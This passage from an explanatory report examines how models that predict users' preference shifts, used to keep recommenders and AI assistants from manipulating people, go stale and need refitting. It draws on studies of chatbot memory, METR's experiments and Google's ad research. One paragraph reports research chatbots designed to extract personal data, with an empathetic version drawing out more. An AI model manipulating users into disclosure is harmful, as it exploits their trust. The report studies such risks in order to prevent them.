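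The 47% figure is imprecise. The question gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have led more people to say they do it. ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten runs, and the share it counted as strategic varied with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. It is safer to conclude that the habit is common than that half of all users have it. The habit also isn't confined to young people, since the promise of recommendations led people both under and over 35 to rate more songs.

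### Acting on a guess about the algorithm

Outside the laboratory, users get no description of the algorithm, so they have to guess how it works. They can evidently learn something from experience. According to *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026), an earlier experiment by Fong, Natan and Pantle found that people notice when a ranking algorithm changes, even if nobody tells them.

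Users' judgement of how much the algorithm helps them is much less reliable. Schleef had people choose lotteries from lists ordered by two algorithms, one designed to benefit the person and the other designed partly to benefit the platform. After ten rounds with each, people were willing on average to pay something for the better algorithm, but the amount had little to do with how much it helped them.

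This suggests that users' beliefs about the policy can become inaccurate, and that a model can go out of date when only those beliefs change. In the music experiment, a sentence or two of instructions produced large differences in behaviour. A popular tutorial on how to "train" the cooking app might have a similar effect on its users. The developers would see users' apparent tastes shift suddenly, with no change to the app, its content or its audience to explain it.

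### Assistants that remember

When a chatbot has a memory, people have new reasons to watch what they say and more ways to control what it keeps. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory feature. Some left out personal details or removed them before pasting text. One had started again in "a completely new environment" because the system kept applying an old requirement to his code. Several wrongly believed that the chatbot remembers nothing once a conversation ends, so they had no reason to hold anything back.

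Other users realize only after telling an assistant something that they want it forgotten. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 such incidents from 146 users. To keep a conversation out of memory, users can open a temporary chat in ChatGPT or Gemini, or an incognito chat in Claude, but they have to do so before they start typing. Otherwise they must find and delete the stored item, or turn memory off altogether. The researchers recruited people who had had this experience, so the study doesn't measure how common it is.

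Users rarely tell an assistant directly what to remember or forget. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memories from the accounts of 80 regular ChatGPT users and found that only 4% followed an explicit request, such as "remember" or "forget". Twenty-five of the 80 users had made at least one such request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates. Users therefore shape what an assistant remembers mainly through what they type in ordinary conversation, so anyone who wants to manage its picture of them has to do so by choosing what to tell it.

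Many people don't try to limit what they reveal. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) points to evidence that users tell chatbots highly sensitive things despite saying they value privacy. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) reports that eight of ten participants showed no sign of protecting sensitive details while they worked on a task. When the researchers added a panel that flagged such details, participants began to anonymise them but made little effort to protect anything the panel missed. As with the hints in the music experiment, a small change to the interface altered what people revealed.

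The chatbot's manner can have a similar effect. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots designed to extract personal data. Some people gave these chatbots details they openly said were made up, but vague answers were more common. Nobody told the version that came across as empathetic that their details were made up, and it collected much more personal information than a harmless chatbot did. If a developer made an assistant warmer, users might tell it more, and a preference dynamics model could misclassify interests they had previously kept to themselves as interests the assistant had created.

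Most of this behaviour is motivated by privacy, whereas Ana skipped the video to get better recommendations. These studies provide much less evidence about people who try to influence an assistant's later answers by how they phrase requests. None of them measures how often people do that or follows anyone's preferences over time. The experimental evidence that users change their behaviour to shape what a system shows them later comes from the music player study.

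Users who hide things for privacy can still mislead a preference dynamics model. Suppose Ana's doctor tells her to cut down on salt, and she discusses this with a cooking assistant only in temporary chats. In those chats, the assistant recommends Japanese dishes, and she comes to love them. If the model learns only from the conversations she allows the assistant to remember, her new taste appears in its data without the recommendations that preceded it, and the model will count the assistant's influence as part of the baseline shift.

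### Measuring the strategic part

The music experiment suggests a way to measure how much of people's behaviour is strategic. The cooking app could tell a random group of users that, for one week, nothing they click on will affect what they see later, and keep that promise. If these users believed it, their clicks should reflect only what each video is worth to them at the time. Ana's chance of clicking on barbecue would rise from 12% to 95%. The difference between this group's clicks and other users' clicks would show how far the ordinary logs misstate people's tastes, and repeating the test after each change of policy would show whether that difference had changed.

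The test works only if users trust the company, and they may not trust one that has recorded everything for years. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees doubted that ChatGPT's memories really disappear from the company's database when he deletes them. A user with similar doubts about the cooking app would keep skipping barbecue videos all week, and the developers would conclude that she really dislikes them.

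## What goes wrong when a stale model is used to prevent manipulation, and how does it show?

A stale preference dynamics model can lead developers to approve a policy that changes users more than they meant to allow, or to block one that would have been harmless. Suppose the cooking app's developers allow a new policy only if they predict it will close less than half of the gap between users' tastes and the policy's target within four weeks. If all users respond at the same speed, and the developers still use the pre-launch k of 0.14 from the earlier example, they predict that the policy will close 1 − 0.86⁴ = 45% of the gap, so they approve it. If k has since risen to 0.24, the policy will close 1 − 0.76⁴ = 67% of the gap.

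An error of this size doesn't always change the decision. The developers would have blocked the policy under either value of k if the limit had been 40%, and allowed it under either if the limit had been 70%. But with a limit of 50%, any k above 0.16 is too high, so a much smaller error would have led to the same wrong decision.

A penalty fails in the same way. Suppose the policy adds 0.55 to an engagement score, and the developers subtract the share of the gap they expect the policy to close. With the stale k, the policy scores 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so it looks better than no change, which scores zero. With the true k, it scores 0.55 − 0.67 = −0.12.

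Developers make the opposite error, wrongly blocking a policy, when users' responses have weakened. If k has fallen from 0.24 to 0.14 through habituation and the developers still use 0.24, they predict that a policy will close 67% of the gap and block it, when it would have closed only 45%. This mistake is harder to discover than a wrong approval, which produces logs of users moving faster than predicted. A blocked policy produces no logs, so the developers will notice the mistake only if the weaker response also appears under the policies they do run.

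### How errors build up over a long forecast

In this example, the two forecasts differ by 10 percentage points after one week and by 22 after five, then converge because users end up at the target whichever k is right. Not all preferences have such an end point, and a general bound on the error grows faster than the length of the forecast.

Let ε be the most by which the model can misstate the probability of any event at the next step, given the user's current state. Statisticians call this the total variation distance between the predicted and the true distribution. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and pair a real user with a simulated one who starts in the same state and faces the same policy. While the two are in the same state, they can be matched so that the chance of their parting at the next step is at most ε. Before the reward at step t they have had t − 1 chances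 to part, so the probability that they have done so is at most (t − 1)ε. Once they have parted, their rewards at any step differ by at most 1. Over H steps, then,

error in total value ≤ ε × (0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = εH(H − 1)/2.

With ε = 0.01 and H = 20, the forecast can be off by up to 1.9 out of a possible 20. With H = 40, it can be off by up to 7.8 out of 40, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the possible error. If two policies are compared over 20 steps, each forecast can be off by 1.9, so the policy with the higher forecast is certain to be better only if its lead exceeds 3.8.

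This is a worst case, and real errors will often partly cancel. But the bound holds only if ε covers every state the new policy leads users into, and developers can estimate the error only in states that appear in their logs. If deployment raises ε from 0.01 to 0.05, the possible error over 20 steps becomes 9.5 out of 20, which leaves very little guarantee that the forecast is accurate.

### Searching for the best policy also finds the model's mistakes

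Developers usually compare many policies and deploy the one with the best score, which makes them more likely to underestimate its harm. Suppose twenty candidates would each close 55% of the gap, and the model's forecasts have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each candidate has a 16% chance of a forecast below the 50% limit, but there is a 97% chance that at least one of the twenty does. The lowest forecast will be about 46% on average. All twenty policies exceed the limit, including the one that looks safest, even though the model has no overall bias.

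Reinforcement learning searches far more than twenty policies, and it moves towards policies the model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. When Carroll and colleagues tested their learned model, its scores for the trained policies still correlated strongly with the true ones, but their simulated users had not changed since training. Staleness adds systematic errors. For example, a model that has missed the growth in type B users will underestimate the harm of policies that work by influencing them.

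Something similar happens when online platforms use early results to predict later ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. One participant described "metric gaming", in which a team finds that engagement at 7 days predicts engagement at 60 days, then sends notifications every seven days to raise the early figure. The early figure goes up, but it no longer predicts the later one, because users who return only for a notification differ from those who previously returned on their own.

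### When few people are left without the system

A penalty on induced change also needs an estimate of the baseline shift. The direct way to measure this shift is to observe people who don't use the system. Before launch, nobody uses it, but once most people have adopted it, the remaining non-users are few and probably unusual.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, lost much of its comparison group in this way while studying how AI tools affect programmers' productivity. In an experiment in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly assigned whether they could use AI for it.

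By February 2026, METR considered the results an unreliable guide to the current effect. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people, so AI adoption was not the only cause.

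The ten developers who returned from the first experiment took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because the missing people and tasks are those for which developers expected AI to help most. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a 6% speedup overall. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. When TFD made a deliberately generous allowance for the missing half, the overall figure rose to about 20%, but TFD warns that no such adjustment can truly correct for tasks that nobody recorded.

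The study measured time spent on tasks, not preferences, but the cooking app could run into the same problem. Suppose the app raises liking for barbecue by 5 points a year among light users, who make up 70% of its users, and by 30 points among heavy users, who make up the other 30%. The true average effect is 12.5 points. The developers ask for volunteers to be randomly assigned to a year with or without the app, and 60% of light users agree but only 10% of heavy users do. The average effect among the volunteers is 6.7 points, so the experiment finds only about half of the app's influence, even though the random assignment is sound. If the developers apply this result to everyone, they will attribute the rest to the baseline shift and leave it out of the penalty.

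METR is considering several new designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade more people to comply. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back tasks they prefer to do with AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also help prevent this, but more of them would refuse to take part and the estimates would be less precise. METR also plans to use questionnaires and records of ordinary AI use, which don't require anyone to work without AI.

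Paying Ana to give up the app for two weeks would be like running a short, intensive experiment. It would show only the beginning of the baseline shift, starting from the tastes she has after years of using the app. The tastes of someone who has never used it might develop quite differently. Even people who have never used the app may be eating more barbecue because their friends use it.

Keeping a comparison group is easier than recruiting one later. Collis, in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, describes how platforms such as Facebook measure the combined long-term effect of many changes using holdout groups, which are randomly chosen users who don't receive the changes. These users are less likely to object than METR's developers, since they don't lose anything they already rely on. But like any users kept on an old policy, they can't provide a baseline for life without the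 platform.

### Checking predictions by cohort and tenure

The easiest way to detect a stale model is to compare its predictions with the newest data. The developers should do this separately for each cohort and tenure, because errors in different groups can cancel out. If new users click on barbecue 8 points more often than predicted, long-standing users click on it 8 points less often, and the two groups are equally large, the overall error is zero. The developers should also keep old forecasts, so that they can compare January's predictions for June with what happened in June.

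Where the error appears gives some indication of its cause.

| Where errors rise | Likely cause | What else could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| In new cohorts, from their first week | Change of population | A new sign-up page that changes how people start |
| Above a certain tenure, in every cohort | Change within users | The users whom the model predicted best have left |
| In all cohorts and tenures, from one date | An outside event or an update | A new layout that changes what people click on |

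One month of data is not enough to fill in this table, because everyone who joined in March has the same tenure in June. The developers need several months of data to see different cohorts at the same tenure. A year of monthly cohorts gives 78 combinations of cohort and tenure. If the developers flag a combination whenever its error would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, they will get about four false alarms even when the model is good.

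Carroll and colleagues argue that confirming that a model predicts users' behaviour can give confidence in using it to penalize unwanted preference shifts. This check covers only clicks, so it is reasonable if the choice model, which links preferences to clicks, is right. If the choice model is wrong, the error in predicted clicks can rise while the predictions about preferences are still good.

In the conditional logit, the chance that Ana picks a barbecue video over a baking video depends only on β multiplied by the difference in their value to her. If β is 2 and the difference is 1, the chance is 88%. If the observed rate falls to 73%, her preference for barbecue over baking may have halved, or β may have halved because she now picks less carefully. Both explanations fit this pair exactly, but other pairs can help to distinguish them. A lower β would bring all her choices closer to even,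 including those between bread and cake, while a change in her taste for barbecue would affect only choices that involve it. This test would still fail if she had lost interest in cooking altogether.

A rise in activity can also mislead. In a Bing experiment that Sigerson and colleagues cite, Microsoft deliberately made search results less relevant. At first people put more effort into refining their searches, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A choice model that treats activity as a sign of liking would have counted the early effort in favour of the worse results.

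One could avoid the choice model by penalizing changes in behaviour instead of changes in preference, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this would lose information about the underlying preferences. A penalty on changes in clicks would apply equally to a user who has come to like barbecue and one who has learned a better search term.

### What a randomized holdout adds

A heatwave can set off an alarm based on prediction error, but keeping a holdout group of users on the old policy removes most of this problem. The developers use the model to forecast the difference between this group and users on the new policy, then compare the forecast with the actual difference. If the model predicts that the new policy will raise barbecue's share of clicks by 6 points over three months, and the actual difference between the groups is 11 points, the model has misjudged the policy's effect on clicks,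 even if there was a heatwave.

The comparison may need to run for a long time. Facebook removed some of the ranking terms that demote poor content, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. Sigerson and colleagues recount that these users were more active by most measures after one month, with about 0.4% more impressions, but less active than other users after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above that of a holdout group after three months.

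Workshop participants thought that such reversals were rare and that the literature overstates them because they are interesting. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This is somewhat reassuring if a company only wants to know whether a change helps or hurts, but much less reassuring about a penalty on preference change, which depends on the size of the effect. At Pinterest, a new kind of badge raised the number of daily users by 7% soon after its introduction but by only 2.5% in the long run.

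Effects can also grow over time. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora to nine groups and kept them there for 21 months. The group with the most advertising heard more than twice as many ads as the group with the least. Over the full period, listening was about three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a month-long experiment would have suggested. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the Pandora researchers also tried to estimate the long-term effect from ordinary logs, without using the random assignment. A range of statistical methods often gave biased answers, and some got the direction wrong. A preference dynamics model fitted only to logs may have the same weakness. The experiment measured listening rather than taste, but it is a rare case in which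 researchers could check long-term estimates from logs against the results of random assignment.

Holdouts also have problems. Companies often keep updating the product for everyone outside the holdout, so after a year the comparison measures the combined effect of many policies, and developers can't tell which one the model misjudged. Recommendation algorithms may also learn from both groups' data, so that each group affects what the other sees. Sigerson and colleagues add that experiments tend to include too many highly active users and miss people who join later. Long experiments are also expensive, so platforms mostly reserve them for major changes.

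### How Google separated immediate from learned responses

A holdout measures the total effect of a new policy, but modeling preference dynamics requires separating two parts of that effect. Ana may click on more barbecue videos because the app shows her more of them, or because months of barbecue videos have changed how she responds. The first effect disappears as soon as the old policy returns, while the second remains for some time.

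Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google measured the second effect on its search page, testing whether the ads people had seen made them more or less inclined to click on ads. Running an ordinary experiment for longer did not work well. The learned effect was often much smaller than the immediate one, so even a slight change in the immediate effect, caused by a season or a system update, could be larger than the learned effect. They found it "basically impossible" to adjust for such changes by modelling.

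The redesigned experiment had three stages. First, both groups used the same system, to confirm that they behaved alike. Then one group saw the new version for months while the other kept the old one. Finally, both groups saw the same version again, so any difference between them at this stage must have come from what they had experienced earlier. The drawback is that the result isn't available until the end.

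To follow the change as it happened, the researchers also drew a new group each day from a large pool of people. This group saw the new version that day and the old version at almost all other times. The researchers compared it with the people who had been seeing the new version all along. The next table applies this method to the cooking app, assuming that barbecue normally gets 20% of clicks, summer adds 3 points, the new policy immediately adds 6, and three months of exposure add 5 more.

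| Group | Policy for the past three months | Policy today | Barbecue's share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | Old | Old | 20 + 3 = 23% |
| Drawn for today only | Old | New | 20 + 3 + 6 = 29% |
| Long exposure | New | New | 20 + 3 + 6 + 5 = 34% |

The long-exposure group differs from the holdout by 11 points, which is the total effect, and from the group drawn today by 5 points. The 5-point difference is the learned effect alone, because both groups are measured in the same season and under today's policy.

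Hohnhold and colleagues report results for ten changes to the number of ads and the way Google ranked them. Under each change, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. As *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits* (2023) relates, the best-fitting curve was

change after time t = a × (1 − e^(−rt)),

where a is the eventual change and r the speed. This is the same curve that the type A and type B users follow, with k = 1 − e^(−r) for each unit of time. The level that people approached differed between the ten changes, but a single speed described all of them reasonably well. This is encouraging for forecasting, since a speed measured under one policy might then apply to another. It is still a result about ad clicks, and Google measured it for whole groups. A mixture of fast and slow users can produce an average that looks much like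 a single curve, so a good fit doesn't show that individuals follow it.

These studies usually lasted about three months, which may be too short. Sigerson and colleagues quote the Google researchers as saying that the learned effects in mobile phone experiments were still growing after many weeks. The same paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), attributes the learned effects to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on, including the quality of the pages the ads led to. Google eventually cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

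*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method, used by Microsoft, that needs only the two groups of an ordinary experiment. It subtracts the change in the old-policy group from the change in the new-policy group. If the app's experiment began before summer, the new-policy group goes from 26% to 34% and the old-policy group from 20% to 23%, so the learned effect is 8 − 3 = 5 points, as before. But if summer also makes the new policy more effective, say by 2 points, this method wrongly includes those 2 points in the learned effect and gives 7, an error that using the group drawn afresh each day would have avoided.

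The cheaper method is more precise. In a simulation with a true speed of 0.333, it estimated 0.339 with a standard error of 0.052. A version of Google's design that split the same users into 14 groups estimated 0.581 with a standard error of 2.107, which makes it practically useless for estimating a speed such as k. A large company can avoid this problem by including more users, but a small app may not have enough.

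An example from Sadeghi and colleagues shows why the early response can be a poor guide to what people want. In an experiment on the Microsoft News home page, a button for the Mail app replaced one for Outlook.com, and clicks on the button rose 28%. The gain shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe people were clicking out of habit, expecting Outlook.com, until they learned the button had changed. Microsoft stopped the experiment early to avoid annoying its users.

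Both methods can go wrong if people delete the cookies that identify their browsers, since they may then switch groups, or if users in different groups influence each other. More importantly for preference dynamics, users can learn to respond differently without their tastes changing. After three months, Ana might click on barbecue more often because she likes it more or because she has learned that the app's barbecue recipes are reliable. Either reason could contribute to the 5 points, so the developers would still need ratings or interviews to tell them apart.

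### Accurate for this policy, wrong for the next

A model can pass all these checks and still be wrong about a policy that nobody has deployed, because the current policy may rarely make the recommendations that the model gets wrong. For example, barbecue videos shown to type B users might make up only 2% of the app's current recommendations, and the model's predictions for them might be off by 30 points. This adds 0.6 points to the average error. If a new policy raises their share to half, the same mistake adds 15 points.

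Platforms have run into this problem in practice. Participants in a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues generally agreed that a formula for predicting long-term effects works well only for the kind of change it was learned from. For example, using a formula learned from notifications to judge a change in ranking could be very misleading. Hohnhold and colleagues could predict users' responses to a fairly wide range of changes to Google's ads, but they found changes to page design much harder to model.

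Developers who train a model on some users and test it on others who had the same policy learn only how well it predicts under that policy. A better test is to leave out all the data from one policy, train on the rest, and predict what happened under the omitted policy. Hohnhold and colleagues note that several of their experiments tested similar changes, and that ignoring this when dividing the data can seriously overstate a model's accuracy. For the same reason, near-copies of the omitted policy should be left out too. This allows few tests, because each policy counts as one case, however many users it had.

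The developers could also test the new policy on a small random group before releasing it to everyone. *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (2019) recommends using a short experiment to estimate the immediate and learned effects separately, checking that the immediate effect is steady, and then extrapolating the learned effect. This gives direct evidence about the new policy, but it exposes participants to the influence that the model was meant to predict in advance.

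## How often must the model be refit?

The right interval between refits depends on how fast users' responses change, how much harm an out-of-date forecast does, what a refit costs and how quickly useful data arrive. Nobody seems to have published an interval for a preference dynamics model of people who use AI assistants. *Human-Oriented World Model* (2026) proposes a related model of an individual's dynamics that keeps updating as new feedback arrives, but it gives no interval and leaves it to experiments to determine whether such updates improve the model. The developers of the cooking app would have to work out an interval from their own data, and a few simple formulas show what they would need to measure.

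### Balancing an old model against the cost of a new one

Suppose a newly refit model causes no avoidable loss, and each week of age adds a fixed amount, a, to the loss it causes per week. Over an interval of T weeks the weekly loss rises from zero to aT, so it averages aT/2. Each refit costs c, which comes to c/T a week when spread over the interval. The total is

average weekly cost = c/T + aT/2.

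A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + a/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2c/a).

If a = 2 and c = 100, the best interval is √100 = 10 weeks.

| Weeks between refits | Cost of refitting, per week | Loss from staleness, per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 40 | 42.5 |

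Because the rule uses a square root, a poor estimate of how fast users change raises costs fairly little. If users change four times as fast as the developers think, the developers will refit half as often as they should, but their costs will be only 25% higher than necessary. They can estimate a roughly by keeping their old models and testing each one on the newest data. If a model from ten weeks ago does 20 units a week worse than a fresh one, a is about 2.

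Putting a and c in the same unit is harder. The company bears most of the cost of a refit, which includes computing, engineers' time and the risk of releasing a faulty model. But much of the loss from a stale model falls on users, whose tastes the app changes more than anyone intended. A company that counted only its own lost revenue would therefore underestimate a and refit too rarely.

A refit model is also already old when it goes into use, because collecting data, training and checking take time. If these steps take L weeks, the model starts at age L instead of zero, which adds aL to the weekly loss. With a = 2 and a delay of six weeks, this adds 12 a week to the minimum cost of 20. The best interval is still ten weeks, because the extra 12 is the same for every interval. Cutting the delay to two weeks would save 8 a week, more than the app would save by moving from a five-week interval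 to a ten-week one.

These results assume that loss grows in a straight line. That is reasonable if k, the speed at which users' tastes move, wanders at random and the loss is proportional to the squared error in k, because the expected squared error of a random walk grows in proportion to time. If k drifts steadily in one direction, its squared error grows with the square of the model's age. When a model t weeks old causes a weekly loss of bt², the average cost is

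c/T + b(L² + LT + T²/3),

and the term LT means that a delay now shortens the best interval. With b = 0.2, which gives the same loss at ten weeks as before, the best interval is about 9.1 weeks without a delay and 6.9 weeks with a delay of six.

### When the model enforces a limit

Balancing costs makes sense if a little more error is only a little worse. A limit on preference change is different, because a small error can turn a correct decision into a wrong one. In the earlier example, the developers limited the change to half of the gap in four weeks and estimated k at 0.14, but the policy would exceed that limit if k were above 0.16.

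If k rises by 0.002 a week, it reaches 0.16 after ten weeks. The data behind the model must therefore never be more than ten weeks old, so

delay + interval ≤ 10 weeks.

If the delay is six weeks, the developers must refit the model at least every four weeks, however expensive refitting is. If the delay is twelve weeks, no interval is short enough, because the estimate is already out of date when the developers start to use it.

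They can still allow for the drift in advance. With a delay of twelve weeks and an interval of four, the data will be up to sixteen weeks old, so they should plan for a k of 0.14 + 16 × 0.002 = 0.172. At that speed the policy would close 53% of the gap, and they would block it. The allowance is only as accurate as their estimate of the drift. A sudden change, such as a new kind of user arriving after a launch, could use up the whole margin in a week.

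### How much old data to use

Refitting every week does little good if each refit averages a full year of data. But a model fitted only to last week's data will be noisy, so developers also have to choose how far back the data should go.

Suppose they estimate some quantity, such as the average response to barbecue videos, by averaging all observations from the last W weeks. There are n observations a week, each with noise of variance σ², and the true value moves by Δ a week. The average observation is W/2 weeks old, so the estimate lags behind the truth by ΔW/2. Averaging nW independent observations leaves noise with variance σ²/(nW). The expected squared error is therefore about

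Δ²W²/4 + σ²/(nW).

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the best window:

W = (2σ²/(nΔ²))^(1/3).

With σ = 1, n = 1,000 and Δ = 0.01, the best window is the cube root of 20, or about 2.7 weeks. The next table compares it with other window lengths. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error.

| Window in weeks | Error from lag | Error from noise | Typical error |
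|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 2.7 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| 26 | 0.130 | 0.006 | 0.130 |

Using half a year of data makes the error more than five times as large as it needs to be, even though the estimate looks far more precise. An ordinary confidence interval reflects only the noise, so the developers could not detect the lag from it.

Because of the cube root, an app needs eight times as much data to halve its best window. Small groups need longer windows than large ones. If 20% of the observations come from type B users, the best window for them is 4.6 weeks, compared with 2.9 weeks for type A. The formula assumes observations are independent, but a thousand clicks from fifty people contain much less information about how people differ than one click each from a thousand people. For a preference dynamics model, n is closer to the number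 of users than to the number of clicks.

A short window may contain too little data. Estimating the part of the baseline shift that recurs every June requires logs from several Junes, and a neural network may need far more examples than the window provides. Developers can instead keep old data and give recent data more weight, or train the old model a little further on recent data. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the developers of the language model LLaMA 2 started with 1.5 million publicly available comparisons between responses and kept them in the training data throughout. Keeping old data makes sense for the parts of people's judgements that don't change, but old records of how users respond to the system can bias the estimate toward past behaviour for as long as they remain in the data.

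### Effects that take months to appear

The developers can learn within seconds whether Ana clicked on a video, but they can learn about an effect that takes twelve weeks to unfold only from users they first observed at least twelve weeks ago. This limit applies only to models of dynamics, and no amount of computing removes it. Even if the developers refit every night, their newest complete evidence about twelve-week effects would come from people who started twelve weeks earlier. In the cost formula, this is a delay of at least twelve weeks, which adds at least 24 a week when a = 2. That is more than the entire cost of refitting and ageing at the best interval.

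The app's developers could partly get round this by adapting the method demographers use to calculate life expectancy. Demographers take this year's death rates at each age and calculate how long someone would live if those rates applied throughout their life, which saves waiting for everyone born this year to die. Similarly, the developers could measure how tastes moved last week among users grouped by how long they have used the app. New users would show what happens in the first week of use, and people who joined eleven weeks ago would show what happens in the twelfth. Chaining these movements together gives a twelve-week forecast based entirely on recent movements, though it still requires some users who joined months ago.

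The chain is accurate only if today's newcomers will respond in their twelfth week the way today's twelfth-week users do. If the most responsive users tend to leave, those who remain after eleven weeks will be less responsive than the newcomers as a group, and the forecast for the newcomers will be too low. The long-standing users may also have spent their first two months under another policy, which affects how they respond to the current one. For a policy that started three weeks ago, the chain has only three links.

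Developers could fill in the missing weeks with a curve learned from earlier policies. Google found that a single speed described how users learned to respond to ten different changes in its ads, which suggests that this can work for similar policies. But as the month-long chatbot trial illustrated, curves that match for four weeks can differ completely by week eight. Developers who use such a curve should treat it as provisional until some users have completed the full twelve weeks.

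### Refitting the parts at different speeds

A preference dynamics model contains several estimates, and new data about them arrive at very different speeds, so it makes little sense to refit them all on one schedule. The table gives a reasonable refitting schedule for each estimate in the cooking app. These schedules follow from the arguments above, and nobody has tested them on a real system.

| Part of the model | What the developers need to update it | Reasonable pace |
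|---|---|---|
| Shares of each type of user | Enough recent behaviour to tell the types apart | Weekly or faster |
| Choice model | Ratings, or a week in which clicks have no later effect | After each change to the interface, the policy or the underlying AI model |
| Baseline shift | A randomly chosen comparison group, and past years for seasonal effects | Weekly for current events, yearly for seasons |
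| Long-run response of each type | People followed for the full length of the effect | Every few months |

Updating the shares quickly is enough when only the mix of users has changed. Long-run responses can be refit on a slower schedule because a weekly refit would mostly process the same evidence, with only one more week of newly completed histories. These responses may still change quickly, in which case the developers need a wider safety margin, because refitting more often cannot give them the months of data they don't yet have.

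Research on lending gives some evidence for recalibrating a model in some cases and retraining it in others. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) studies a model that predicts credit risk, using 1.35 million loans made between 2007 and 2018. In each of nine years, a rule could leave the model alone, retrain it, recalibrate it or do both. Recalibrating adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing how the model ranks borrowers by risk. The rule generally recalibrated the model after a moderate change in the data if the probabilities had become inaccurate, and retrained it after a severe change.

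The selected version of this rule cost about 73% less than retraining every year and lost only a little accuracy in ranking borrowers. Its reliability also varied less from year to year. The 73% figure assumes that retraining costs five times as much as recalibrating. Rahman and Tabassum chose the rule's thresholds using the same nine years on which they report the results, so a lender choosing them in advance would probably do less well.

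Recalibrating a preference dynamics model could correct next week's predictions without correcting its forecast for a new policy. Lucas saw the same weakness in adjusting an equation's constant.

### Schedules, alarms and cost estimates

The formula for the best interval gives a fixed schedule. Developers could instead refit when a measure of error or drift crosses a threshold, or whenever they estimate that a refit is worth its cost. Researchers have compared these approaches on ordinary prediction tasks, such as predicting flight delays, but not on models of preference change.

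*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) proposes CARA, a method that measures a model's staleness by its errors on new data, weighting each error by how similar the case is to those on which people are currently using the model. In the paper's example, a property firm's customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, the firm's model makes more errors, but hardly any that affect its customers. CARA then subtracts the errors the model would have made on data from its training period, so that errors on a task that was always hard do not count as staleness.

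Anyone using CARA must measure retraining in the same unit as staleness, for example by counting one training run as 150 wrong predictions. CARA then uses past data to find the rule of a given kind that minimizes the total of the two. One version retrains when the current staleness passes a threshold, another when the accumulated staleness does, and a third after a fixed number of batches of data.

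Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared these with ADWIN, a common alarm that goes off when a model's recent error rate differs from its earlier one by more than chance would explain. For reference, they also calculated the best possible schedule in hindsight. The table shows results for three real datasets, averaged over a range of retraining costs.

| Prediction task | Method | Cost above best possible schedule | Average number of refits | Accuracy |
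|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | CARA, threshold version | 8% | 2.4 | 68% |
| | ADWIN | 286% | 20.0 | 72% |
| | Never refit | 17% | 0 | 64% |
| Flight delays | CARA, threshold version | 6% | 27.7 | 60% |
| | ADWIN | 86% | 24.0 | 62% |
| | Never refit | 141% | 0 | 54% |
| Type of forest | CARA, threshold version | 26% | 16.6 | 66% |
| | ADWIN | 74% | 43.2 | 80% |
| | Never refit | 189% | 0 | 53% |

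CARA had a much lower total cost in every case because it refitted less when refits were expensive, whereas ADWIN did not factor in that expense. On the electricity data, even never refitting cost far less than refitting at each ADWIN alarm. The paper's abstract also claims that CARA is more accurate than the alarms, but on these averages ADWIN was more accurate on all three tasks. If the cost of a wrong prediction is set too low, CARA will reduce its total cost by tolerating errors. In a model meant to prevent manipulation, those errors would let the app change people more than intended.

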